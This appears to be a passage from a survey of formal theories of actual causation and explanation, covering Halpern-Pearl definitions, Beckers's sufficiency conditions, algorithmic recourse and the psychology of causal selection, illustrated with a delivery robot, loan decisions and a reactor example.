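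Blame and responsibility can differ. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one, unknown to them all, has live bullets, that marksman has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10. A court might also judge blame by what someone should have known. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects has no blame given their own beliefs, but may have a lot given what a careful doctor would have believed. Neither measure covers intentions or available alternatives, so Chockler and Halpern do not offer them as a theory of moral responsibility.

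### Explanations depend on what the recipient knows

An explanation has to tell its recipient something new. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, represent a person's knowledge as the set of contexts that the person considers possible. In the simplest case, where the person knows the model, a statement explains an outcome to them if it meets four conditions:

1. The outcome occurs in every context they consider possible.
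2. In each of those contexts where the statement is true, it is enough to count as a cause of the outcome.
3. No part of the statement would do by itself.
4. They consider it possible that the statement is true and possible that it is false.

Suppose an operator knows the original robot's rules and can see on camera that the robot has halted and the door is closed, but cannot see whether anyone is in the path. Two contexts are possible, one with a person in the path and one without. "A person was there" meets all four conditions. "The door was closed" fails condition 4, because the operator already knows it, and condition 2, because the door did not cause the halt if a person was there.

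A second operator has no camera and knows only that the robot has halted. Three contexts are now possible:

| Possible context | "A person was there" | "The door was closed" |
|---|---|---|
| Person, door closed | True, and a cause | True, but not a cause |
| Person, door open | True, and a cause | False |
| No person, door closed | False | True, and a cause |

"A person was there" is again a full explanation. "The door was closed" is only a partial explanation, because it can be true without being a cause. Halpern and Pearl measure the goodness of a partial explanation by the probability that it is a cause, given that it is true. If the three contexts are equally likely, "the door was closed" has a goodness of 1/2. In their example, Victoria is tanned, and the explanation offered is that she went to the Canary Islands. There is a 90% chance that it was sunny there, and otherwise the tan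 came from a tanning salon, so the trip is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9.

A statement can score high on goodness and still be a useless explanation. The presence of oxygen is almost certainly among the causes of a forest fire, but it hardly explains why the forest burned. Halpern and Pearl therefore also measure explanatory power, which is the probability that, if the statement is true, the outcome will occur with the statement as one of its causes. This is calculated from the probabilities held before the outcome was known. Oxygen scores low because forests usually contain oxygen without burning, while a dropped match scores much higher.

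The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors had measured explanatory power by how likely an explanation makes the outcome, whether or not it is a cause. On that measure a falling barometer explains rain very well, whereas on Halpern and Pearl's it has no explanatory power. In the corridor example, a closed door guarantees that the robot halts, so Gärdenfors's measure gives it 1. If a person is in the path half the time, Halpern and Pearl's measure gives it 1/2, because the guard causes the halt in half of those cases. A more detailed explanation tends to have more power but is less likely to be true, and Halpern and Pearl offer no rule for balancing the two.

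A recipient may also not know how the system works. Someone who knows that Mr Johansson spent years working with asbestos may still need to hear that asbestos causes lung cancer. Halpern and Pearl therefore allow an explanation to include part of the causal model. A passer-by in the corridor can see the person but needs to learn that the robot has a guard. An engineer who knows the rules and has read the whole log has nothing left to learn, so no statement counts as an explanation for that engineer.

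*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) restates a later version of the definition, in which making the explanation true by intervention must be enough to produce the outcome in every context the recipient considers possible. A fact the recipient already knows can still count, but only as a trivial explanation.

Even a full explanation may not help the operator get the robot moving, because the closed door would still block it after the person left. Sander Beckers's rival definition addresses this problem.

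### The choice of variables

A common objection is that verdicts depend on which variables the modeller includes. The original robot and the "or" robot each halt exactly when there is a person, a closed door or both. Yet when both are present, the person alone is a cause in the original model, while only the pair is a cause in the "or" model. This difference comes entirely from the variables for the two routines. An investigator with only a record of people, doors and halts could not tell which model was right.

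Halpern considers it desirable that what counts as a cause depends on the modeller's choice of variables. In one example, lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to burn down a forest, so only the two together count as a cause. If the modeller adds variables recording whether the fire came from the match alone, the lightning alone or both together, the match and the lightning each count as a cause on their own. Halpern argues that including such variables shows that we care how the fire came about, and that the verdict should reflect this.

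This reply is fairly convincing for a robot with hand-written routines, since the routines are in its program and leaving them out would make the model less accurate. It is weaker for an agent whose behaviour comes from a trained neural network, which may have no separate part that corresponds to a door rule.

Whether the 2015 definition counts an event as a cause can depend on which of several accurate sets of variables the model uses. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, an engineer flips a switch so that a train takes the right-hand track rather than the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train would have arrived either way. If the variables describe which tracks are blocked, the flip is not a cause of the arrival. If they describe which track the train ran on, the flip is a cause, because we can suppose that the switch was left alone while holding fixed that the train did not run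 on the left, and the train then would not arrive. The same problem arises when a robot reaches its destination by one of two equally good corridors.

Adding a variable can also produce an explanation with little content. Halpern and Pearl describe a television that sometimes loses its picture for no known reason. Some failures have no explanation if the unknown reason is left among the background factors, but if it is given its own variable, it can serve as the explanation. They compare this to explaining mysterious events by naming gods. An "unknown fault" entry in a robot's log could likewise count as an explanation under the definition, even though an engineer would learn little from it.

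### Normality

Another objection is that people can judge two cases differently even when the cases have the same equations. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, called this a serious defect of the earlier definition and concluded that causation must involve more than structural equations. To fix this, Halpern added a theory of what normally happens.

The 2015 version handles some of these cases without help. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive. Under the older versions, it is a cause, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. Under the 2015 version, it is not a cause by itself, but it is part of one that also includes the assassin's restraint.

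A variant of this example is a counterexample to all three versions. The assassin adds the poison, but only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we keep the poison in the coffee and take out the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. This seems wrong, because the bodyguard only neutralised a threat that the antidote had prompted. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore accept a witness only if the imagined situation is at least as normal as the actual one. Poison without antidote cannot be a witness because it contradicts the assassin's plan and is therefore less normal than what happened.

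This filter can change what counts as the cause of the delivery robot's behaviour. The person alone counts as a cause only because of an imagined situation in which the path is empty, the door is closed and the door rule fails to fire. If the rule is reliable, that situation is less normal than the actual one, so the filter excludes it. That leaves no witness for the person alone, and the cause becomes the person and the closed door together, as it was for the "or" robot. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) acknowledges a similar dependence in the bottle story, where Suzy's degree of responsibility varies with the chosen ranking. An investigator who uses normality therefore has to justify a ranking of situations as well as a model.

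### Disagreements between definitions

The definitions agree about simple but-for causes, but in harder cases they often disagree. Halpern gives an example in which company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. The verdict depends on how much pollutant is enough to kill them:

| Amount that kills the fish | 2015 version | 2001 and 2005 versions |
|---|---|---|
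| 120 kg | Each company is a cause | Each company is a cause |
| 80 kg | Only A is a cause | A is a cause, and so is B if A could have dumped between 21 and 79 kg |
| 50 kg | Only the pair is a cause | Each company is a cause |

In the 80-kilogram case, the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause. It would be strange for that to depend on amounts A might have dumped but didn't. Halpern suggests that degrees of responsibility and blame are better suited to such cases than a stricter or looser definition of cause.

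Definitions by other philosophers fail on different cases. Hitchcock's 2001 definition follows one causal path at a time and holds everything off that path at its actual value. Suppose a person sets off both a camera and a laser scanner, either of which halts the robot. Without the person, neither sensor would fire and the robot would drive on, so the person is a but-for cause. But the person isn't a cause under Hitchcock's definition, because when either sensor's path is tested, the other sensor is held as triggered and the robot halts anyway. Hall's account has trouble with a measure that passes if at least one of two people votes for it. If both do and a machine counts the votes, neither vote is a cause under his account, because removing one would change the machine's count.

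Critics object to adjusting definitions of causation after each new counterexample, a process Gößler and colleagues call "Textbook Example Guided Analysis Refinement". Halpern admits that nobody can prove such a definition right, and that one can at most show it is useful. This is less of a problem for an overseer than it may seem, because all three Halpern-Pearl versions accept any cause that the but-for test identifies, and the disputes mostly concern backups, redundancy and threats that never materialised. However, safety engineers build backups and redundancy into autonomous systems, so such cases may be more common there than in everyday life.

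### Causes without a causal model

Halpern and Pass keep the central idea of the 2015 definition but remove the need for structural equations. In their version, A is a cause of B if:

1. A and B are both true.
2. There is some true statement C such that, if A had been false and C had still been true, B would have been false.
3. No weaker statement than A would do.

A is a but-for cause of B when C is held fixed. In the corridor example, C is "the door rule did not fire". If no person had been there and the rule had still not fired, the robot would not have halted.

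The definition works with any account of what would have happened otherwise, including David Lewis's, which uses the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. Halpern and Pass proved that the definition gives the same results as the 2015 version in causal models, as long as C only combines plain facts about the values of variables.

Outside causal models, it covers statements that the older definitions cannot express. A cause can be an either-or statement or a belief, which is useful for agents that act on what they believe. *Causal Kripke Models* (Ding, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2023) similarly extended the Halpern-Pearl definitions by adding possible worlds. In one of its examples, a team decides not to send a robot a command because the robot might malfunction. The cause is the possibility of a malfunction, even if none ever happens.

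The new definition also permits backtracking, which means supposing that if something had been different, its causes would have been different too. For example, one might reason that if the robot's door rule had not fired yesterday, the door must have been open. In a structural causal model, intervening on the rule leaves the door closed. Park, Yang and Icard (2026) go further in *Counterfactual spaces* and argue that a theory of counterfactuals need not involve interventions at all. They distinguish between whether a student who failed an exam would have passed if *forced* to attend a revision class and whether the student would have passed if *observed* to attend.

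The difficulty now is deciding which statements may serve as C. If C can be any either-or statement, every truth is a cause of every other truth, and the definition is useless. Restricting C also affects what counts as a cause. Suppose Bob is in a room with a bomb that only a secret 100-digit code can defuse. He runs away, and the bomb explodes. By the 2015 definition, running away is a cause of the explosion because he could have entered the right code. If C may contain only plain facts, the result under the new definition depends on what Bob would actually have entered if he had stayed, so running away is not a cause unless he knew the code.

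Halpern and Pass find the new answer more reasonable for a 100-digit code, but they think the older answer is arguably right for a one-digit code, since Bob could have tried every digit. Similarly, if a planning agent gives up its search, whether giving up caused the failure seems to depend on whether the agent had any realistic chance of finding a plan that worked.

### Time and continuous change

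An agent's actions change what it observes, and its observations change what it does next. The Halpern-Pearl definitions normally exclude such loops. The usual solution is to remove the loop by using a separate variable for each moment, so that the robot's position at second 5 affects its camera image at second 6. Halpern reports that using such variables in the bottle story changes nothing essential.

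This works less well for quantities that change continuously, such as speed or temperature. Park and colleagues object that the usual assumption of discreteness severely limits what structural models can represent. In 2022, Halpern and Spencer Peters extended the models to allow continuous time, but they did not define actual causation for the extended models.

*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) instead represents the world as a sequence of timed actions, each of which may switch a continuous process into a new mode. In its example of a simplified nuclear reactor, the core temperature rises by 35 degrees a second if a pipe has ruptured, by 55 if the cooling system has failed, and by 100 if both have happened.

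| Time | Event | Core temperature | Rise per second afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | The pipe ruptures | −50° | 35° |
| 15 s | The cooling system fails | 300° | 100° |
| 20 s | Someone measures the radiation | 800° | 100° |
| 26 s | Someone repairs the pipe | 1,400° | 55° |

The core passes 1,000 degrees at 22 seconds. Khan and colleagues find what they call the primary cause by identifying the period in which the temperature reaches that level for good, then the reactor's mode at that time, and finally the action that switched on that mode. That action is the failure of the cooling system. The radiation measurement is the last action before the core reaches 1,000 degrees, but it has no effect on the temperature.

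Khan and colleagues check the answer with a modified but-for test, replacing the cause with an action that does nothing. With only the pipe ruptured, the core would have been at 685 degrees by 26 seconds, well below the threshold. But if nobody had repaired the pipe, the rupture alone would have taken the core to 1,000 degrees at 35 seconds. The rupture is therefore a backup cause that occurs before the actual one, which does not happen in their account when all change is discrete. To handle such cases, their test removes the primary cause, looks for a new one in the altered sequence, removes that too, and repeats until none remains.

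They prove that the outcome then disappears or the sequence of actions becomes impossible, unless one of the relevant modes was already on at the start. They note that this does not show their definition is correct, since a definition that always picked the last action would also pass.

A more practical limitation is that the definition names only one action. With the cooling system failure alone, the core would have reached only 555 degrees by 26 seconds, so the rupture was also necessary for the temperature to pass 1,000 degrees by then. An accident investigator would want both failures in the report. Khan and colleagues recognise that the rupture contributed but leave indirect causes and compound effects to future work.

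## Which causal explanations tell a user what to change?

The person in the corridor caused the robot's halt under the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. But if the operator asks that person to step aside, the robot still won't move, because the door rule then applies. An explanation can therefore correctly identify what caused an event and still be a poor guide to changing the outcome. Sander Beckers and others have tried to work out what an explanation must contain before someone can safely act on it.

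### Causes as handles

Many scientists and statisticians think of causes as means of manipulating their effects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. The philosopher James Woodward applied this view to explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He holds that a successful explanation must let its recipient answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question", which means seeing how the outcome would have changed if the factors mentioned had been different. A log entry reading "halt state entered" fails this test because it mentions no factor that the reader could vary.

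In *Causal Explanations and XAI* (explainable AI), Beckers (2022) turns Woodward's account into formal definitions for causal models. Beckers also requires an explanation to name the variables that nobody may tamper with if the explanation is to hold. The main example is a bank loan rather than an autonomous agent, but its arithmetic makes the distinctions easy to check.

The bank approves a loan if the applicant's income plus five times their savings comes to more than 225,000. Savings depend on income and on an initial deposit, and people with very high savings also rent a safety deposit box:

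- Savings = 0.3 × income + deposit
- Box = 1 if savings > 1,000,000, otherwise 0
- Loan = 1 if income + 5 × savings > 225,000, otherwise 0

Everyone who has a box gets a loan, because their savings alone put them far above the threshold. A program trained on past applications could learn this pattern, and some explanation methods would report that having a box is sufficient for approval. But a rejected applicant who was advised to rent a box and did so would still be rejected. Renting it would be an intervention that replaces the second equation and leaves income and savings unchanged.

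### Three kinds of sufficiency

An explanation can be useful because it states conditions that guarantee an outcome. But a guarantee is only as good as its assumptions about what else might change. Beckers distinguishes three versions:

- Weak sufficiency: setting the factors to the stated values produces the outcome in every context, provided nobody intervenes on anything else.
- Direct sufficiency: setting the factors to the stated values produces the outcome whatever values anyone forces on the other variables.
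- Strong sufficiency along a set of variables N: setting the factors to the stated values fixes every variable in N, including the outcome, whatever anyone does to the variables outside N.

The variables in N carry the factors' influence to the outcome. Beckers calls them safeguarded because the guarantee holds only if their own equations still determine their values.

Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient for a loan, because five times that amount is 225,005 and the bank would approve even an applicant with no income. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 are only weakly sufficient. They result in savings of 40,000, so the total of income plus five times savings is 250,000. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that this income and deposit are sufficient, and the applicant decides to keep less in savings and spends 20,000. The total falls to 150,000 and the bank refuses the loan.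 Beckers thinks this applicant would be right to be upset.

Beckers keeps this explanation but adds a condition. The income and the deposit are strongly sufficient along savings, so the bank should say that they are enough as long as the applicant leaves the savings alone. Another remedy would be to give only directly sufficient explanations, but that would exclude this one and others that work through an intermediate step.

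Direct sufficiency implies strong sufficiency along some set, and strong sufficiency implies weak sufficiency. The converses are false, as the delivery robot example shows. If nobody interferes with the robot's routines, a closed door guarantees a halt whether or not a person is in the path, so the closed door is weakly sufficient. It is not strongly sufficient along any set, because the routine that fires depends on whether a person is there. A person in the path is strongly sufficient along the guard, because as long as the guard works, the robot halts whatever anyone does to the door or the door rule.

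### What would have had to be different

A rejected applicant wants to know what would have led to approval, such as how much more they would have had to earn. Beckers gives the example of someone with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, which give a weighted total of 200,000. The income accounts for 22,500 of the savings, so the remaining 2,500 must have come from a deposit.

| Situation | Income | Savings | Income + 5 × savings |
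|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Higher income, savings held at 25,000 | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 |
| Higher income, savings rise with it | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 |

Both new totals only equal the threshold, so the applicant would need an income of just over 100,000 in one case and just over 85,000 in the other. The second figure is lower because, in that case, each extra 1,000 of income also adds 300 to savings, which the bank counts five times.

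Beckers's definition of a counterfactual explanation covers both answers. A factor's having its actual value x rather than another value x′ explains an outcome, relative to a witness W and a set of safeguarded variables N, if:

1. x together with the actual values of W is strongly sufficient for the outcome along N.
2. x′ together with the same values of W is strongly sufficient for a different outcome along N.

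The witness has the same role as in Halpern's 2015 definition, but the safeguarded variables are new. In the 100,000 answer, savings are the witness. In the 85,000 answer, the deposit is the witness and savings are safeguarded.

Holding a variable fixed is nearly the opposite of safeguarding it. Keeping savings at 25,000 while income rises requires someone to intervene, for example by spending the extra money, whereas safeguarding savings requires that nobody intervene. An applicant who hears only "just over 85,000" can't tell which is meant, and might get the raise, spend some of the savings and be refused the loan again.

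### Actual causes as parts of explanations

Sometimes no short counterfactual explanation exists. Beckers describes an approved applicant with an income of 250,000, a deposit of 50,000 and therefore savings of 125,000. Changing income alone would not have led to a refusal, because the deposit contributes 250,000 to the total. Changing several variables at once could have, but an explanation becomes less useful the more variables it changes.

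For such cases Beckers defines an actual cause, using the idea of a good sufficient explanation. A sufficient explanation is good if no other explanation of the same outcome in that situation manages with only some of its factors or safeguarded variables. A factor's having value x rather than x′ is then an actual cause if:

1. x is part of a good sufficient explanation of the outcome.
2. Putting x′ in its place does not give an explanation that is at least as good, meaning one that needs no additional factors or safeguarded variables.

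The fortunate applicant's income of 250,000 guarantees approval by itself, while 200,000 would not. Earning 250,000 rather than 200,000 is therefore an actual cause of the approval. This would be useful to know if the applicant were considering taking a lower-paid job and spending their savings.

The second condition excludes some strange advice, such as lighting fires to protect buildings. Suppose a short circuit starts a fire in an office building, and the fire sets off sprinklers that put it out. The sprinklers go off exactly when there is a fire, and the building burns down only if there is a fire without sprinklers. The fire is then strongly sufficient, along the sprinklers, for the building not to burn down, and it is even a good sufficient explanation.

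Under Beckers's definition, the fire is not an actual cause of the building's survival, because the absence of a fire would have guaranteed the same outcome without relying on the sprinklers, which can malfunction or be sabotaged. Replacing "fire" with "no fire" therefore improves the explanation. The sprinklers going off is an actual cause, because if they had stayed off, the building would have survived only if there had been no fire.

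An actual cause in this sense is less useful to an overseer than a counterfactual explanation. Changing the cause removes one guarantee of the outcome, but something else may still produce it. Beckers proves that every counterfactual explanation contains at least one actual cause, but an actual cause need not provide a counterfactual explanation.

The definition is almost the same as one that Beckers (2021) reached in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* without considering action. The earlier paper starts from the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for its effect. Beckers combined six notions of sufficiency with two of necessity to get twelve definitions. One is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition, and Beckers recommended another because it gave better answers on the standard examples. The agreement between the two lines of argument is somewhat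 reassuring, though Beckers developed both. Neither paper tests whether people who receive such explanations make better choices.

### When the inputs affect one another

Many explanation methods ignore the difference between the 85,000 and 100,000 answers because they assume that a model's inputs do not affect one another. Beckers calls this assumption Independence and proves that, if it holds, most of the distinctions above disappear:

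- Weak, strong and direct sufficiency are equivalent.
- It makes no difference to a counterfactual explanation whether the witness contains all the other inputs, some of them or none.
- Any part of a good sufficient explanation is an actual cause, and a direct one.

The first result holds because any combination of values that someone could force on independent inputs could also arise by itself in some context. Weak sufficiency covers every context, so it covers all those interventions too. The second result holds because, if a higher income had no effect on savings, savings would stay at 25,000 whether or not anyone held them there.

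Independence rarely holds in practice, and researchers assume it mainly because causal models are hard to obtain. The theorems show that a method relying on this assumption cannot determine whether a guarantee survives tampering, or whether one change triggers others.

Assuming Independence makes the advice too demanding in the loan example, but it can also make advice too weak. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a bank that lends if a person's income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. For an applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5, a raise of 0.5 looks sufficient. But if the applicant spends a fraction α of any extra income, the raise has to be 0.5 / (1 − α). If α is 0.8, that is 2.5, five times as much, and if α is 1 or more, no raise is enough.

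A method that assumed the delivery robot's two routines were independent would advise disabling the guard to get the robot moving, but this would not work because the door rule would then fire.

### Why removing the person does not free the robot

Under Beckers's definitions, "there was a person in the path, rather than nobody" is a counterfactual explanation of the halt, relative to the witness R = 0 (the door rule is silent), with the guard safeguarded.

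The operator's difficulty comes from the witness, which holds R at 0, meaning that the door rule doesn't fire. During the halt, nobody had to do anything to keep R at 0, because the guard had fired. Once the person leaves, the guard stops firing and the door rule fires, unless the door is open or an engineer has disabled the rule. An operator who can't change the robot's program can therefore keep R at 0 only by opening the door.

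The definitions also allow an explanation with an empty witness, namely that there was a person and a closed door rather than an empty path and an open door. Both routines are safeguarded. The operator needs this explanation, even though the door is not an actual cause of the halt under either Halpern's 2015 definition or Beckers's, because it describes a change that would get the robot moving without any further help. For someone planning an action, a useful explanation has a witness that is empty or that will stay true after the change.

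Christopher Hitchcock discusses the same gap between explaining and planning in *Actual Causation: What's the Use?* (2017), which Shimizu summarises in Japanese. In his version of the stone-throwing story, Suzy breaks a window and Billy, who would have thrown if she hadn't, never throws. Someone looking back will naturally hold fixed that Billy didn't throw. But Chris, who wants to save the window, can't take this for granted, because stopping Suzy would make Billy throw. Hitchcock argues that knowing an actual cause helps people put together a strategy with several steps, which for Chris means stopping Billy as well as Suzy.

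Hitchcock warns that one step of a strategy can backfire without the others. A city council might require cyclists to wear helmets to reduce head injuries. Drivers may then pass helmeted cyclists more closely and cause more crashes, and the law might also put people off cycling, which the council wants to encourage. The council can deal with these side effects by building cycle lanes and making helmets cheaper, but if it passes only the law, head injuries might even increase.

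Fischer (2021), in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, proposes separate names for causes that call for different kinds of action:

| Kind of cause | What it takes to prevent the outcome | Example from the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Changing this cause alone | A person in the path when the door is open |
| Path-changing | Changing this cause and then blocking a backup | A person in the path when the door is closed |
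| Contributing | Changing this cause and others that are already active | A person or a closed door, if one rule halts the robot for either |

(Each kind includes the ones above it, so the table gives cases that don't fit a simpler kind.) Path-changing causes can be especially awkward because the backup may become active only after someone has dealt with the first cause. An operator would see in the robot's log that the guard had fired and the door rule had not, and so might have no reason to think about the door.

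Removing a path-changing cause can also make matters worse. In Fischer's example, a fuse blows every time someone switches on a toaster. The fuse is preventing a short circuit and a fire, although it seems to be what keeps that person from making toast. An engineer who tried to free the robot by disabling its guard would make the same mistake. The door rule would keep the robot halted at first, but if someone then opened the door, the robot would drive towards the person.

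If the operator has to deal with both the person and the door anyway, it may not matter which of them caused the halt. Fischer (2023) raises this objection to the usual definitions of actual causation in *Actual Causation and the Challenge of Purpose*. Suzy and Billy would each have broken the bottle, so anyone trying to save it has to stop both, whoever would throw first. Fischer concludes that distinguishing a cause from a pre-empted backup can matter for assigning responsibility but be of little use for prevention.

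Fischer's objection seems right for the operator in the corridor. The distinction matters more to an engineer checking whether the guard works. Fischer also acknowledges that the distinction sometimes helps with prevention. In the example of the prisoner and the loaded gun, a rescuer only needs to stop the gunman who is going to fire. Fischer suggests that people may need several concepts of cause, depending on their purpose. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues take a similar approach to simulated crashes, using a separate kind of explanation for what would have prevented them. There is also some evidence that people tend to cite causes that are good places to intervene.

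### Cost, feasibility and who can act

Beckers's definitions do not rank the changes that would work. They treat earning just over 10,000 more and adding just over 5,000 to savings as equally acceptable ways for an applicant to get the loan. Beckers mentions in a footnote that someone could assign each intervention a measure of how burdensome it is, and cites work on algorithmic recourse against unwelcome decisions.

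The loan example also comes from that work. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) points out that ordinary counterfactual explanations describe the situation a person needs to reach but not how to reach it. Its method looks for the set of interventions that would reverse the decision with the least effort. To check a proposed action, it works out the hidden factors from what is known about the person (in the loan example, the deposit), applies the intervention and solves the equations again.

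Karimi and colleagues measure how difficult a change is by dividing it by the variable's range. On that measure, adding 5,000 to savings is about twice as difficult as earning 10,000 more. Many applicants would disagree, which shows how much the recommendation depends on the measure chosen.

The researchers also tested their method on German credit records. The model rated a 32-year-old man who had asked for $1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. A method that ignored causal links advised him, in effect, to wait six years. The causal method advised him to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. For 50 rejected applicants, following the non-causal advice took on average 39% more effort with one type of prediction model and 65% more with another. These figures depend on the researchers having the right causal model. They decided in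 advance which variables affected which, then fitted the equations to the data.

An explanation may also name a cause that the user cannot change. Karimi and colleagues divide variables into those that nobody can change, such as race, those that change only as a result of other changes, such as a credit score, and those that a person can change directly, such as a bank balance. Which group a variable belongs to depends on who is acting. For the operator in the corridor, the door rule is like a credit score, because the operator can safely silence it only by opening the door. An engineer can disable the rule directly. Waymo could change its cars' confirmation rules but could not have prevented the San Francisco power cut.

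Beckers's discussion of fairness gives an extreme example. A company hires applicants only if neither Billy nor Cindy objects. Billy rejects everyone who is religious, and Cindy rejects everyone who is not. A religious applicant would still have been rejected if they were not religious, so the decision does not depend on religion in the but-for sense. Beckers's definition still identifies the applicant's religion as an actual cause of the rejection, through Billy's objection. The applicant could not get the job by changing what this explanation identifies, but the company has good reason to stop Billy from judging applications.

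The effect of an action also depends on how someone carries it out. A person who borrows money from their family to increase their bank balance will usually keep saving part of their income. Karimi and colleagues call this an additive intervention, because it adds to the existing causes of the balance rather than replacing them. One action can also change several variables at once. A new job may change both income and length of employment, and if the person in the corridor leaves through the closed door and props it open, the robot is free to move. Constraints also differ between individuals, and *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) examines how adding individual constraints affects causal recourse.

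### Advice that takes effect later

Beckers assumes a fully known, deterministic model and leaves weaker assumptions to future work. Even if an explanation correctly identifies what would have worked in the past, the same action may not work later, because conditions change before anyone can act on the explanation.

Plečko and colleagues illustrate this with a student who fails an exam and can retake it two weeks later. The student's score is 1 point for attending office hours, plus twice their ability, minus their stress, plus their sleep. The last three are hidden factors that average zero across students, and the pass mark is 1. The student did not attend and scored 0. If nothing else had been different, attending would have raised the score to 1, enough to pass.

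On the second attempt, however, only ability stays the same. If stress and sleep take new random values, the same equations give a student who attends office hours a 50% chance of passing and a student who doesn't about a 29% chance, so attending helps but doesn't guarantee a pass. In a harder fortnight, with typical stress one unit higher and typical sleep one unit lower, the chance of passing after attending drops to about 14%.

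An overseer faces the same problem whenever an agent tries again, because conditions may have changed since the first attempt. For example, someone else may have walked into the corridor by the time the operator has opened the door. If the agent succeeds after the overseer changes something, the change may not be the reason, since some second attempts succeed without one.

More data may not settle whether advice would work for a particular person. Plečko and colleagues construct two causal models that produce identical observations and experimental results. For a person who has a score of 0.5 and needs 1, the recommended action raises the score to 1.5 in one model and leaves it at 0.5 in the other. Ordinary observations and experiments could not show which model was correct, even if the decision rule were public.

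They propose either assuming that hidden factors stay stable in certain respects or collecting data on the same individuals before and after they act. People who oversee machines are often better placed than banks to collect such data. For example, an engineer can log a robot's runs before and after a repair.

Acting on advice can also change the outcome being predicted. A loan applicant who raises their income may become more likely to repay as well as more likely to be approved. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses a causal model to trace how recommended actions affect both the inputs and the real outcome, and gives conditions under which a decision rule can remain stable when people respond to it. The method requires a known causal model, as Beckers's definitions do.

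## Which causes do people cite and expect when they ask why?

The delivery robot's halt had many causes. Someone walked into its path, the guard fired, a dispatcher had sent the robot down that corridor, and an engineer had decided that it needed a guard. An operator who asks why it halted expects to hear about one or two of these. Psychologists call the choice of which causes to mention "causal selection".

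Miller's review concludes that people tend to favour causes that are abnormal, that someone chose deliberately or that someone could have controlled. They also prefer explanations that are simple, general and consistent with what they already believe. They usually find a named cause more satisfying than a probability, even when the probability is correct. Miller also stresses that explaining is a social act, in which speakers fit their answers to what the listener seems to know. This suggests that a program could list every actual cause correctly without giving the explanation people want.

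### Rare causes and common causes

Which cause people mention depends on how the causes combine. *Do as I explain* (Kirfel, Harding and colleagues, 2024) summarises a series of earlier experiments that show this consistently. People tend to mention the abnormal cause if the outcome requires several causes together, and the normal one if any one of the causes would have been enough.

Suppose a person is in the robot's path in one run out of ten, and the door is closed in four out of ten. Today both obstacles are present and the robot has halted. If it halts only when both are present, people should cite the person as the reason. If either is enough to halt it, they should cite the closed door. Halpern used normality to help decide what counts as a cause, but here both obstacles already count as causes or parts of a cause, and normality affects only which one people mention.

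Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, explain the pattern with their counterfactual effect size model. They propose that people imagine many ways the situation could have gone, favouring alternatives that are likely in general and close to what happened. People then judge a factor to be an important cause if it goes together with the outcome across those alternatives. In many cases the measure is the correlation between the two.

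Their example has the same chances as the corridor. A player draws one ball from a box with one green ball and nine black ones, and another from a box with four blue balls and six black ones. The player draws green and blue, and wins. For yes-or-no events, the correlation between a cause C and an effect E is:

φ = [P(C and E) − P(C) × P(E)] / √[P(C) × (1 − P(C)) × P(E) × (1 − P(E))]

If winning requires both coloured balls, the chance of a win is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. For the green ball, the numerator is 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.036 and the denominator is about 0.059, so the correlation is 0.61. For the blue ball, the correlation is 0.024 / 0.096 = 0.25. Players win four times in ten when they draw green but only once in ten when they draw blue, so the green ball seems to matter more.

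This calculation uses the general chances and ignores what happened in this round. To keep the imagined alternatives close to the actual one, the model moves each chance part of the way towards the actual result. If it moves them halfway, the chance of green rises from 0.1 to 0.55 and the chance of blue from 0.4 to 0.7. The correlations are then closer together, but their order is the same:

| Rule for winning | Chances used | Green ball | Blue ball |
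|---|---|---|---|
| Both balls needed | General | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Both balls needed | Halfway to the actual round | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Either ball enough | General | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Either ball enough | Halfway to the actual round | 0.44 | 0.60 |

Like Halpern and Pearl's measure of explanatory power, the model ranks oxygen low as a cause of a forest fire, here because oxygen correlates only weakly with fires. The model applies only to factors that have already passed some test of actual causation, so it would exclude the closed door in the original robot's case, where the door rule was only a backup. CEMA, a program that explains the decisions of driverless cars, uses a similar method.

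Quillien and Lucas found that their model fitted data from earlier studies, but those data could not distinguish it well from its rivals. Their new experiments favoured it. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues later reported less decisive results in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*. They taught 47 students how four hormones in mice affect one another, with causes that usually, but not always, produced their effects, and then asked each student for 56 judgements. A model that ignored what had actually happened to each mouse fitted worst, which supports the idea that people start from the actual case. But the leading model did no better than a new one in which people imagine only a limited number of alternatives, and none of the models predicted the full range of answers.

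### What the listener can do next

Correlation describes the pattern but does not explain why people would follow it. Kirfel and colleagues propose that speakers mention the cause that would be most useful for the listener to act on. Earlier experiments seldom specified whether there was a listener or what the listener wanted, so the researchers designed a game that made both clear.

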